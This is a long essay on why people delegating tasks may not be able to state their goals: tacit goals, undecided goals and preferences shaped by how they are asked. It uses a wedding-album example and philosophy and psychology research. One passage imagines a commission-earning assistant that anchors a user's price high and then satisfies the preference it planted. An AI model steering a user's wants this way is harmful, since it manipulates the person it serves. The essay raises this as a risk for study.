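# Tacit Goals, Indeterminate Goals and Preferences Constructed at Elicitation

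## Three reasons a person may not be able to say what they want

People who hand a task to someone else often cannot say exactly what they want. They may have a definite goal but lack the words for it, which makes the goal tacit. They may not have made up their mind on some point, which makes the goal indeterminate. Or they may give a definite answer whose content came from how the question was asked; psychologists call such a preference constructed. Philosophers and decision theorists have long studied undecided preferences, which they call incomplete, and psychologists have studied constructed ones since about the 1970s. Developers of AI assistants now face all three problems, because a language model that writes or shops for a user has to work from whatever the user manages to express. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which studies people who delegate choices under risk to an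 AI agent, counts the inability to fully articulate one's preferences as a source of misalignment, separate from a real difference in preferences and from technical faults such as hallucination.

In any delegation, the principal is the person whose goal the work should serve, and the delegate is the person or AI system that acts for the principal. Elicitation is any way of getting the principal to express a goal or preference, such as asking a question, having them compare options or name a price, or getting their reaction to a draft. The specification is whatever defines success for the delegate, such as a written statement, a set of examples, a score or a learned model.

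### An album of forty photographs

A woman has 900 photographs of her wedding and asks an assistant to choose 40 for an album. She is the principal, and the assistant, who might be a friend, a designer or a language model, is the delegate. The assistant might ask her how formal the album should be, show her two portraits and ask which she prefers, or show her a draft and see what she takes out. These are all forms of elicitation. The specification is the list of rules or set of approved pictures that the assistant ends up working from.

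Most of the job is easy, but she runs into trouble at three places. She wants portraits that look like her mother. Some of the pictures catch her mother and others seem to show a stranger in the same dress; the daughter can sort them at a glance and cannot give the rule she sorts by. Then there is her father's second wife, who came to the wedding. The woman has not decided whether she should appear in the album. Finally, the printer offers a linen cover at extra cost, and the assistant wants to know the most she would pay for it. If the assistant begins by asking whether she would pay £10, she ends up at £25. If it begins with £100, she ends up at £80. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

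### The rankings that remain admissible

We can distinguish these cases by what the woman had settled before anyone questioned her. In a complete ranking of some options, for every pair, either one option is better than the other or the two are equal. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), either A ≻ B, or A ∼ B, or B ≻ A. We also assume that the ranking is transitive, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. If S stands for everything the principal has settled about the options, the admissible rankings are all the complete rankings that fit S.

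Three photographs, a, b and c, are enough to show how this works. If ties are allowed, there are thirteen complete rankings of them. Suppose the woman has settled only that a is better than b. Five rankings survive:

- a ≻ b ≻ c
- a ≻ c ≻ b
- c ≻ a ≻ b
- a ≻ b ∼ c
- a ∼ c ≻ b

If she has also settled that b is better than c, the only ranking left is a ≻ b ≻ c, which puts a above c even though she may never have compared the two.

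*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) uses the same idea to sort questions about preferences. A question is determined if the preferences supplied entail or refute the answer, and undetermined otherwise. The definition depends on the preferences available to the reasoner, which for a delegate are the principal's statements. She has normally stated only part of what she has settled, so more rankings fit her statements than fit S. To the assistant, which portraits look like the woman's mother and whether the second wife should appear are both undetermined, because nothing the woman has said answers either question. The two cases differ in S, which the assistant cannot infer from her statements.

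S therefore has to include more than she can put into words. If she would pick one portrait of her mother over another on sight by applying a standard she already has, that comparison belongs to S. The condition about the standard matters because people can also make up a verdict on the spot, and watching one pick isn't enough to tell which happened.

### Tacit and indeterminate goals

With a tacit goal, only one ranking of the options at issue is admissible, and the principal can apply it but cannot state it, as with the portraits. An indeterminate goal leaves several admissible rankings that disagree about something the delegate has to decide. For example, some rank an album that includes the second wife above the same album without her, and others rank it below.

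Without the words "at issue", the second definition would cover nearly everyone, because almost nobody ranks all their options or needs to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person choosing among five objects knows that she prefers one of them to all the rest, so she has no reason to rank the other four. Likewise, the woman need not rank the hundreds of pictures that she would leave out of the album whatever view she came to. Her goal is indeterminate only where the open comparisons affect the album. A single goal can therefore be tacit about portraits and indeterminate about guests. It usually makes more sense to ask which points are open than to ask whether the goal as a whole is.

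Indifference is different from indeterminacy. If the photographer took two nearly identical frames a second apart and she is content with either, she has ranked them as equal, and the assistant may choose one at random. She is not indifferent about the second wife, because she is not content with either answer.

The encyclopedia entry makes a similar distinction, dividing incomplete preferences by how they could be resolved. A preference is uniquely resolvable if a complete preference already lies behind the apparent gap and the person can discover it by introspection, inference or some other means. It is multiply resolvable if it is "genuinely undetermined" how the gap will close. Indeterminate goals match the multiply resolvable kind well. Tacit goals are uniquely resolvable, but that category also includes gaps that come from ignorance. For example, the woman may have no view on paper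 weight because she has never heard of it. If she wants pages that lie flat, and only one of the available papers does that, her wishes and the facts already determine the answer, and she lacks only information.

The entry's remaining kind, irresolvable incompleteness, fits the scheme less well. The woman might think that nobody can weigh loyalty to her mother against kindness to the second wife. Lecture slides by Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, describe the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, where the person has not yet definitively compared two options, and assertive incompleteness, where the person denies that they can be compared at all. Taken literally, the denial rules out every complete ranking, because a complete ranking compares everything. The simplest repair is to put only her positive comparisons into S and leave the denial out. Several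 rankings are then admissible, as with any indeterminate goal, but she would not accept any of them as the view she was working towards.

Two other situations look like tacit goals to a delegate. The woman may have forgotten to mention that she wants no pictures of the speeches, but she could state that goal. The photographer may be unable to explain how he lights a face, but that is a tacit method, a skill in doing the work, whereas a tacit goal is a standard for the result.

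### Constructed preferences

The linen cover needs a different kind of definition. *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's review of two decades of research on how people choose, describes preferences as often "constructed—not merely revealed—in the process of elicitation". A person can construct an answer by anchoring and adjustment, starting from a number at hand and moving away from it until the result seems reasonable. Because the adjustment is imprecise, the starting number influences the answer.

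A maximum price can be written as a ranking. For each price, the woman compares having the linen cover and paying that price with having the plain cover and keeping the money. If she prefers paying less to paying more, every complete ranking of these options has a cut-off above which she would rather keep the money. Suppose she has settled only that linen is worth at least £5 to her and that £150 would be absurd. Then any cut-off in between, including £25 or £80, gives a ranking consistent with what she has settled. The choice between £25 and £80 came from the opening number rather than her goal.

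A constructed preference is one that the principal did not hold before the elicitation procedure began and whose content depends on that procedure. An equivalent way of asking would have produced a different answer. Such dependence violates what Slovic calls procedure invariance, the principle that a person's preferences should not depend on how they are elicited.

Neither condition is enough on its own. Suppose the woman had firmly settled on £50, and an opening question about £10 pulled her answer down to £40. Her answer depended on the procedure, but she already had a preference, and the question distorted her report of it. Or suppose she has £600 for the whole album, is willing to put whatever is left towards the cover, and learns that printing costs £540. Her limit is £60. She had never thought of that number before, but she calculated it, and any sensible way of asking would lead her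 to the same answer.

Researchers have often used "constructed" more loosely than this, which has caused confusion. *Values and preferences* (2011), a review article on preference construction, identifies two meanings. If "constructed" means that a preference changes across contexts, the review argues, then all preferences are constructed, because context affects nearly every part of judgment and choice. If it means that the person calculates the preference while choosing, then many preferences are constructed, and the useful question is how much calculation went into each. The two-condition definition needs to be narrower than both of these. For example, a woman who likes colour prints on the fridge and black and white in an album has a preference that changes with context, but she may have settled every part of it.

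In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) write that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they use cues to build specific preferences from more basic values. There is room for construction when the basic values allow several specific preferences, because the cues then determine which one the person forms. If the values allow only one, the person works it out from them. Fischhoff and colleagues also note that the world supplying the cues may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative.

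### The state before a question and the origin of an answer

"Tacit" and "indeterminate" describe what a principal had settled before being asked, while "constructed" describes how the answer came about. The three terms don't form a scale from clear to vague, and two of them can apply to the same case. The woman's goal was indeterminate as to price before the assistant asked about the cover, and her answer of £80 was constructed.

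People usually construct a preference when several rankings fit what they have already settled. If only one ranking fits, only one answer is faithful to the person's goal, and the question can change her answer only by causing a mistake. If several fit, several answers are faithful, and something other than her goal has to determine which one she gives. But a person with an indeterminate goal need not construct an answer, because she can say that she doesn't know. And a person with a tacit goal can construct one when she is asked for more than she can give. Pressed for the rule behind her choice of portraits, she might say that her mother should be smiling, and then go on picking pictures in which her mother is not.

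Settling an open question also differs from appearing to report a settled answer. Suppose the printer needs the files by Friday and the assistant asks about the second wife. The woman replies that she hasn't decided, thinks about it overnight, and chooses two group pictures and no portrait. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls the pressure she is under "decisional inescapability", because people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. The woman has now ruled out some of the rankings that were open to her, and she knows that she did so. When she says £80 for the cover, by contrast, she says it as if recalling a fact, and she and the assistant both come away believing that she had the figure before she was asked.

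The assistant ought to treat these two answers differently. It can record the choice about the second wife as a decision made under a deadline, which the woman may want to reopen if her father objects. It is likely to record the £80 as a fact about her and rely on it again when the printer offers a matching box. Slovic also uses "construction" for deliberate work of the overnight kind, and recommends more of it, but reserving the word for answers mistaken for reports of existing preferences makes it easier to see what went wrong with the cover. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because even an openly made decision may depend partly on whether the assistant raised the matter with a list of names or with a photograph of the second wife laughing beside the woman's father.

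The delegate often chooses the question, so it has some power over any answer the question helps to form. An assistant that earned commission on linen covers could start by suggesting £100, be told £80, and then satisfy exactly the preference it helped to form. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if aligning an AI system means only satisfying the preferences people express, that definition cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gains their compliance "by shaping what humans come to want".

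### How recent work on AI assistants mixes the kinds

Several recent papers on language models describe users as constructing preferences that they already have. *DimSteer* (2026) presents an interface that gives writers controls for stylistic dimensions, such as how warm or direct a message should be. It cites Slovic for the claim that people often construct their preferences through interaction, but then describes the benefit as helping writers recognise preferences they had not named. A person can only recognise a preference they already have. A control for warmth will help some writers put an existing wish into words, while others will have had no view until they saw the control. Both groups will move the slider, and its position will not show which group a writer belongs to.

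The mixture is easy to see in *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) because the paper models the shopper mathematically. Its title says that agents should help users construct preferences, not just elicit them, and its example is a novice buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. In the formal model, however, the shopper has a target item in mind from the start, and her preferred value for every feature is the target's value. The agent's questions, examples and explanations increase the number of features she can answer about, but never change her answers. By the definitions above, the simulated shopper's preference was settled before the conversation began, and only her access to it grows.

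*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more explicitly between intents a user has not yet expressed and intents the user has not yet formed, and points out that a clarifying question doesn't help with the unformed ones. To train models for such users, it simulates a person with a tree of requirements that exists before the first message and runs from broad to specific. For example, the user knows that a poem should include an animal, and discovers during the conversation that it should be a pet, and then a cat. The paper acknowledges that this models discovery rather than construction, since the assistant can only bring out possibilities the user already leans towards. It also acknowledges that a real user may start with no direction at all, which would give the assistant more influence over what the user comes to want. Training only on these simulated users gives a model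 practice with cases like the mother's portraits but not the second wife, because every simulated user already has a right answer for the model to find.

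## Tacit goals: settled but hard to put into words

The idea that people can apply a standard they cannot state comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher of science. His book *The Tacit Dimension* opens with the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his main examples resembles the problem of the mother's portraits. We can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others, but we usually cannot say how.

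According to *Tacit knowledge* (2020), the claim describes tacit knowledge only negatively, as whatever is not "tellable", so the claim's meaning depends on what we count as telling. The essay's typical examples of tacit knowledge include throwing and seeing a face in a few hastily drawn lines.

### Tacit methods and tacit goals

Most such examples concern tacit methods. A cyclist can easily say that she is trying to stay upright and get to the shops, but she cannot describe how she balances. Polanyi himself stressed skill. In a 1958 passage that appears in the short essay *Polanyi*, he called knowing an "active comprehension of things known, an action that requires skill". People use skills to pursue some end, and in the standard examples the end is obvious.

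A tacit method usually causes little trouble for delegation. If the photographer cannot explain how he lights a face, the woman can still hire him, or hire someone who lights faces differently, because she will judge the pictures and not the lighting. A tacit goal is more of a problem, because even a highly skilled delegate may not know which result to aim for.

The two also differ in what counts as a mistake. When a cyclist gets her method wrong, the bicycle falls over. Even face recognition has an outside check, since you can find out whether the man across the street is your old teacher by asking his name. The woman sorting portraits has no such check. All the pictures show her mother, but whether one of them "looks like her" depends on the woman's own standard, so if the assistant doubts a verdict, it can only ask her again. She can still make mistakes by that standard, for example if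 she is tired or looking at a thumbnail.

In one sense she did state her goal, because she asked for portraits that look like her mother. Her sister could probably work from those words alone, but the assistant cannot, because it never met the mother. Whether a principal has stated a goal therefore depends partly on the listener.

### How hard the goal is to state

Some tacit knowledge is harder to put into words than the rest. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds that Polanyi's term had combined. Relational tacit knowledge is what we could in principle describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do although we cannot describe how, such as balancing on a bike. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living among others who have it.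 In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins calls the relational kind the key to separating the three. This makes sense, because some things seem impossible to express only because nobody has tried very hard.

Collins was classifying knowledge, but his categories also suggest a rough way to grade goals by how hard they are to elicit. The easiest are wishes the principal hasn't mentioned but would state if asked directly, like the one about the speeches.

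The principal can state some tacit goals with help. Suppose a portrait photographer notices that the woman turns down every picture taken from below, and suggests the phrase "at eye level". She tries it against a dozen pictures and agrees that this was part of what she wanted. Her goal was tacit until then, but only in Collins's relational sense, because a description existed and she lacked the vocabulary for it.

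Other goals can't be captured in a list of rules. Suppose she asks the assistant to leave out anything that would embarrass the family. What embarrasses this family depends on who is feuding with whom, what a joke at the last wedding meant, and how her aunts feel about bare shoulders. A cousin could apply the standard without much trouble, but a written list would be out of date as soon as two feuding aunts made up. This is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

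Somatic knowledge has no obvious counterpart among goals, because it concerns how the body carries out a task. But it does raise the question of whether a formula that predicts someone's choices states her goal. A physicist could write down equations for balancing a bicycle, but the cyclist could not ride by them. An engineer might likewise find a formula that predicts the daughter's choices from measurements of her mother's face, and it might mean nothing to the daughter. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012), a critique of Collins, argues that he blurs the difference between knowledge of a process and the process itself. The engineer's formula describes a process by which the daughter chooses, and we need a further reason to say that it also describes what she wants.

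### What makes an unstated goal definite

If the woman cannot state her standard, we might wonder whether she has one at all, or only a series of reactions to pictures. One answer appeals to dispositions, meaning what she would do if a case came up. On this account, a principal has a tacit goal over some set of options if she meets two conditions:

1. **Steady verdicts.** In reasonable conditions she would give the same verdict on the same options on different days and in different arrangements, and her verdicts together fit a single ranking.
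2. **Recognition.** If someone offered her a correct formulation of her standard, she would accept it as what she had meant, and she would turn down incorrect ones.

The word "would" matters in both conditions because it lets S include comparisons she has never made. Twelve portraits make 66 pairs, and she may never look at most of them side by side. Just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, her goal already settles those pairs if she is disposed to judge them one way.

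The requirement of a single ranking also excludes some steady verdicts. Suppose she reliably prefers portrait a to b, b to c, and c to a. No transitive ranking fits all three verdicts, so they do not yet amount to a goal that a delegate could follow.

"Reasonable conditions" means that she can see the pictures properly, she is not exhausted, and nobody is pushing her towards an answer. We have to set these conditions in advance. Otherwise, we could discard every verdict that spoiled the pattern by saying she must have been distracted, and anyone could pass the test.

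The recognition condition is needed because a person's pattern of verdicts might not reflect anything she cares about, and it gives her a say in what the pattern means. It is also the less reliable of the two conditions. People may accept a formulation because it sounds flattering or plausible, and in experiments on "choice blindness" some people have defended choices they never made.

### Wittgenstein's unformulated definition

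The recognition condition has a different problem with goals like avoiding family embarrassment. If no set of rules captures the goal, there is no correct formulation for the woman to recognise.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raises much the same problem in section 75 of his *Philosophical Investigations*. He asks what it means to know what a game is without being able to say it, and whether this knowledge is "somehow equivalent to an unformulated definition" that he would recognise if he saw it written down. He then suggests, again as a question, that his concept is already completely expressed in the explanations he could give, such as describing various games, showing how to construct others by analogy, and pointing to things he would scarcely call games.

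In her commentary *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, Shawver interprets these passages as saying that people learn to make judgments without knowing their criteria, and sometimes when no one could formulate any. Her example is an employee judging whether the boss is in a good enough mood to be asked for a raise. If this reading is right, the recognition condition is too strict, because a person can know perfectly well what she means even if there is no hidden definition behind it.

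The condition can still hold if it requires the woman to recognise a correct continuation rather than a formula. When the assistant proposes new pictures based on those she has approved, she can tell it which ones continue as she meant and which show that it has misunderstood. This fits section 71, where Wittgenstein denies that giving examples is a second-best way of explaining, used when no definition is available. On his account, the speaker intends the listener to use the examples in a particular way, not to find in them a common feature that the speaker cannot name.

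One example rarely makes clear how it is meant to be used. In section 73 Wittgenstein imagines a sample of the colour green and asks what shape it should be. If it is rectangular, someone might take it as a sample of a green rectangle. Likewise, a single approved portrait might be an example of a kind of smile, a kind of light or a camera angle, and the assistant will learn which one only when the woman corrects it.

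Wittgenstein's account implies that examples cannot settle every case. He describes "game" as a concept with blurred edges, and compares it to telling someone to "stand roughly there". A person who says this has not drawn a boundary, so questioning them would not uncover one. The woman's sense of what embarrasses the family may be definite about a drunken uncle but leave open whether a crooked tie counts. Her goal would then be tacit in the clear cases and indeterminate in the borderline ones.

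### Steady verdicts and steady biases

A harder objection is that a consistent bias may produce steady verdicts. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice. A second survey, in which 378 people judged four different nightgowns, also found a position effect.

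Each person chose only once, so the surveys show a tendency across people, not whether any one shopper was consistent. A shopper who always picked the pair on the right would be consistent, but it would be absurd to credit her with a tacit goal of owning stockings displayed on the right.

This shopper fails the first condition, which requires the same verdict in different arrangements. If we shuffle the stockings, she picks whichever pair is now in the same position, so her verdicts do not fit any ranking of the stockings themselves.

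Shuffling the options will not expose a bias caused by a feature of the options themselves. Suppose the woman rejects every portrait that shows her mother in glasses, without noticing that she does. To decide whether this is a bias, we have to ask whether she would stand by the influence of the glasses once she knew about it. Nisbett and Wilson assume that people who were aware of position effects would try to overcome them, which is a good reason to call such effects biases. The glasses were likewise a bias if the woman, once told, is dismayed, says that her mother wore them every day, and puts those pictures back. But she might say that her mother hated them and always took them off for photographs, in which case leaving them out was part of her goal.

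She might also have no idea what to say, in which case her goal never settled whether glasses matter, however consistent her choices had been. This reply makes the definiteness of a goal depend on what she would say on reflection, and the way someone raises the matter could influence her reflection too. But it is hard to see what else could distinguish a bias from a goal. A bias in judging facts leads people away from the truth, but when she chooses portraits, it can only lead her away from a standard she would endorse.

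### Why people's reasons are a poor specification

Asking people for their reasons can fail to draw out a tacit goal, as the stockings example suggests. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgment by applying a theory about what would plausibly cause a judgment of that kind, rather than by observing what caused it. They pair Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell with its converse, that "we sometimes tell more than we can know".

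Their clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a long application from a candidate for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the candidate had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the candidate on four counts and then estimated how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other women, the observers, guessed how details of this kind would influence such ratings without seeing the application. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

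| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The readers accurately reported what affected their intelligence ratings, but so did the observers, who had read nothing and whose guesses correlated .98 with the real effects. For the other ratings, the readers were wrong in much the same way as the observers. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The same test would be useful for specifications. If the woman's description of a good portrait is what any stranger would write about wedding portraits, the assistant has learned very little about her.

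Another of their studies is closer to commenting on a draft. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. An author with the same belief might tell her editor to protect a paragraph that didn't contribute to the effect she wanted.

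Much of this evidence concerns judgments of fact about the candidate, such as whether she is intelligent, sympathetic or flexible. Liking her is much closer to a preference, and the readers' reports were least accurate there. Even so, their mistake was about why they liked her, not whether they did. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. Their findings are a good reason not to treat a principal's explanations of her verdicts as the specification, but a much weaker reason to distrust the verdicts.

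The stronger claim, that people have little or no access to their own mental processes, has held up less well. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics who reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data found signs that the readers had some access to their reasons. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

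Asking people for reasons can also change their verdicts. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports a study that compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed with the experts less than students who had not. In a second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, analysing reasons again reduced agreement with expert opinion, and so did rating every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons can lead people to notice poor criteria and base their choices on them. Rating many attributes seems instead to make the options look more alike.

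Expert opinion is a sensible measure of the quality of a course, and perhaps of a jam, but a poor measure of what a student wants. Someone who likes a runny jam that the experts marked down has not misunderstood her own taste. The jam study therefore shows that giving reasons can change people's judgments, but not whether the new judgments fit their goals better or worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that the change need not be harmful and that the new attitudes might even be better informed. They still expect harm in some cases, because they assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences.

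A person who tries to explain a tacit goal risks replacing a working standard with a made-up rule. Once the woman has said that her mother should be smiling, she may start choosing based on smiles. An assistant that needs both her choices and her reasons should collect the choices first.

### Recovering a policy from verdicts

Psychologists who study expert judgment have a way of doing without reasons altogether, known as policy capturing. The judge rates a large number of cases, each described by the same set of numerical cues. The researcher then uses linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

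predicted rating = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is the value of a cue and each w is its weight. The set of weights is the judge's "policy".

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, applied this method to 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the MMPI personality test results of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of 11 test scores to each psychologist's ratings. The formula's predictions correlated about .77 with the typical psychologist's ratings, so this simple formula reproduced much of the psychologist's judgment.

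Goldberg also had the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions correlated .31. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the person it came from. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists 72% of the time.

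It may seem odd that a copy can outperform the original. The explanation is that the formula applies the same weights every time, whereas psychologists get bored, tired and distracted. In Goldberg's equations:

- accuracy of the formula = G × Rₑ
- accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + a nonlinear part

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses. G measures how closely the judge's formula agrees with that best sum, and Rₛ measures how closely the judge follows his own formula. The nonlinear part is the accuracy he gains from patterns that no weighted sum can capture. With Goldberg's average figures, the formula's accuracy is .68 × .46, or about .31. Multiplying this by an Rₛ of .77 gives .24 for the judge, and the nonlinear part adds less than .05.

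These were judgments of fact, and Goldberg could call the formulas more accurate only because he had the diagnoses. Nobody has a list of correct answers for the portraits. If a formula fitted to the woman's choices gives a different result from hers for a picture, she may have been tired when she judged it, in which case the formula is closer to her goal. Or she may have seen that her mother's smile was forced, which none of the cues recorded. She would have to look at the picture again to find out. A formula will also copy any steady bias. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of their judgments will reproduce it. A formula fitted to the woman's choices would mark down the pictures with glasses, whether or not she would endorse that.

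The fitted weights also don't have to match anything in the judge's head. Goldberg calls a model "paramorphic" if it predicts a person's judgments without necessarily describing how the person makes them. He reports an example from Yntema and Torgerson, who taught people a complicated rule about combinations of size, shape and colour. One person's answers correlated .84 with the correct ones. A linear formula fitted to those answers reached .89, even though the rule was deliberately nonlinear. Dawes found in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that even formulas with equal weights for every cue could outperform clinical intuition. Good predictions of outcomes are therefore weak evidence that a researcher has recovered the judge's own policy.

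Goldberg never asked his psychologists to describe their policies, so his study cannot show that they were unable to. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies that did ask people, and compared the weights they reported with the weights fitted to their judgments. All of the studies found serious discrepancies, but nearly all also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson found the agreement more striking and attributed it to training. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers learn explicit rules for weighing information, and could probably state them before seeing any cases.

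*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes self-insight studies as comparing two recovered models, one that the researcher infers statistically and one that the judge describes. Either recovery can go wrong, so a mismatch might come from clumsy questions or a badly chosen set of cues rather than from the judge's lack of insight.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a direct test of recognition, in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from sets that also described their colleagues' policies. Prescribing has more to do with goals than diagnosis does, since a doctor has to decide how much benefit justifies a given risk. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the policies the researchers had fitted to their decisions. Summaries of a policy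 may simply be hard to recognise, so a doctor's failure to recognise a fitted policy is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Wittgenstein's remarks suggest instead showing the doctor what the policy implies for some new patients and letting her correct it.

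## Indeterminate goals: not yet settled

A person can state a goal in plain words without having settled what it requires. The best-known example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart argues that people who make general rules have two handicaps. They cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and as a result they have a "relative indeterminacy of aim".

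### The toy car in the park

When the legislators make the rule, they have clear cases in mind, such as cars, buses and motorcycles. By adopting it, they decide that peace and quiet in the park is worth excluding them. Then a child turns up with an electric toy car. The legislators never thought about toy cars, so on Hart's account they have not decided whether to give up some peace for the children who enjoy them or to protect it from those children. Whoever deals with the case has to compare the two interests and choose. The choice makes the original aim more determinate, and incidentally settles whether "vehicle" covers toy cars in this rule.

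If a park keeper asked the legislators what they had wanted him to do about toy cars, they would have to decide the matter before they could answer. The case of the woman and the portraits of her mother is different, because she already had a standard for sorting pictures she had never seen.

The legislators could write a more exact rule, such as defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, so that nobody has to choose later. Hart objects that this kind of rigidity settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake in them. He describes it as a vice, known in legal theory as formalism. The woman could similarly avoid thinking about her father's second wife by leaving out everyone who joined the family after her parents' divorce, but that rule would also leave out the groom.

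Some aims leave much less open than others. Hart points out that few circumstances change how we regard the killing of a human being, so a general rule can settle nearly all cases in advance. A requirement to charge a "fair rate" settles only the extremes. A rate so high that it extorts the public, or so low that nobody would run the business, would defeat any purpose the requirement could have. Between those extremes, Hart thinks there is no uniquely correct rate, only reasonable compromises between conflicting interests.

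### The game of dice

A remark printed near section 70 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a similar case with a different outcome. Someone tells a man to show the children a game. The man teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first person says he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the first person must have thought of ruling out dice when he gave the order. He clearly need not have, yet his complaint seems fair. He is telling the man what he meant, and doesn't have to decide anything first.

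Nobody had considered the dice or the toy car beforehand, but the order seems to exclude the dice already, while the park rule leaves the toy car open. Hart writes of the toy car that "we have not settled, because we have not anticipated" the question. But the dice show that a case can be settled without being anticipated. Likewise, the legislators probably never thought about tanks, but no one would need a new decision to keep one out of the park.

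It is also possible to consider a case at length without settling it, as the woman has done with the second wife.

| | Settled | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Considered beforehand** | The motor-car in the park | The second wife in the album |
| **Not considered beforehand** | The dice game | The toy car in the park |

The wording of the order does not explain the difference, because gambling with dice is plainly a game, so the words include what the speaker had excluded. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reconstructs a debate in which Lon Fuller used a similar mismatch against an earlier version of Hart's example. Fuller imagined a group of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. In ordinary speech a truck is a vehicle, but Fuller doubted that the rule should exclude this one, and argued that we cannot tell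 what a rule covers without knowing its purpose.

Purpose helps with the truck, since a memorial makes no noise. It also helps with the dice, since the speaker wants the children to have harmless fun and already thinks that children shouldn't gamble. But it doesn't settle the toy car, because there the rule's purpose conflicts with something else the legislators care about. They wanted peace, but they had never decided how much of it they would give up for the children's pleasure.

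What a person has settled therefore depends on all their existing commitments, including which concerns take priority. If these commitments together imply an answer, the case is settled even if the person never thought about it. S, the set of everything the principal has settled, must include commitments that are not specific to the task, such as the speaker's view of gambling. People's commitments differ, so the same order can settle different things for different people. For a speaker who dislikes gambling for money but has no view about playing for matchsticks, a dice game for matchsticks would be as unsettled as the toy car case.

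A delegate can easily read too much into a purpose. Schauer distinguishes the purpose that a reasonable person might see in a law from what its drafters had in mind. An assistant might include the second wife because it reasonably supposes that wedding albums exist to bring families together. That may be a sensible policy, but the woman has not settled on it.

### Several utility functions at once

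Economists usually represent a person's preferences by a single utility function, which gives each outcome a number. This assumes the preferences are complete. In *The Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person might not always be able to say which of two alternatives they prefer, and suggested that utility would then have many dimensions, but they did not work the idea out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) worked it out in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* by replacing the single function with a set of functions.

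Their theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. If U is the set of functions, then for any lotteries p and q:

p ≽ q if and only if the expected value of u under p is at least its expected value under q, for every u in U

The symbol ≽ means "is at least as good as". The person strictly prefers p to q if p ranks at least as high as q on every function and higher on at least one. If p ranks higher on some functions and q ranks higher on others, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

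A preference has such a representation if it is transitive and meets two other conditions, as well as the trivial one that everything is at least as good as itself. Independence requires that if p is at least as good as q, this remains true when we mix both in the same proportion with a third lottery. Continuity rules out sudden reversals: if p stays at least as good as q while both gradually change, it must still be so at the point they approach. (The theorem also assumes that the possible outcomes form what mathematicians call a compact metric space, as any finite list does.)

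The manuscript version, under the pseudonym Manolo (2002), gives several reasons for dropping completeness. Failing to compare two things is not obviously irrational in the way that violating transitivity is. A decision maker may also be a group whose members want different things, such as the woman and her husband choosing the album together.

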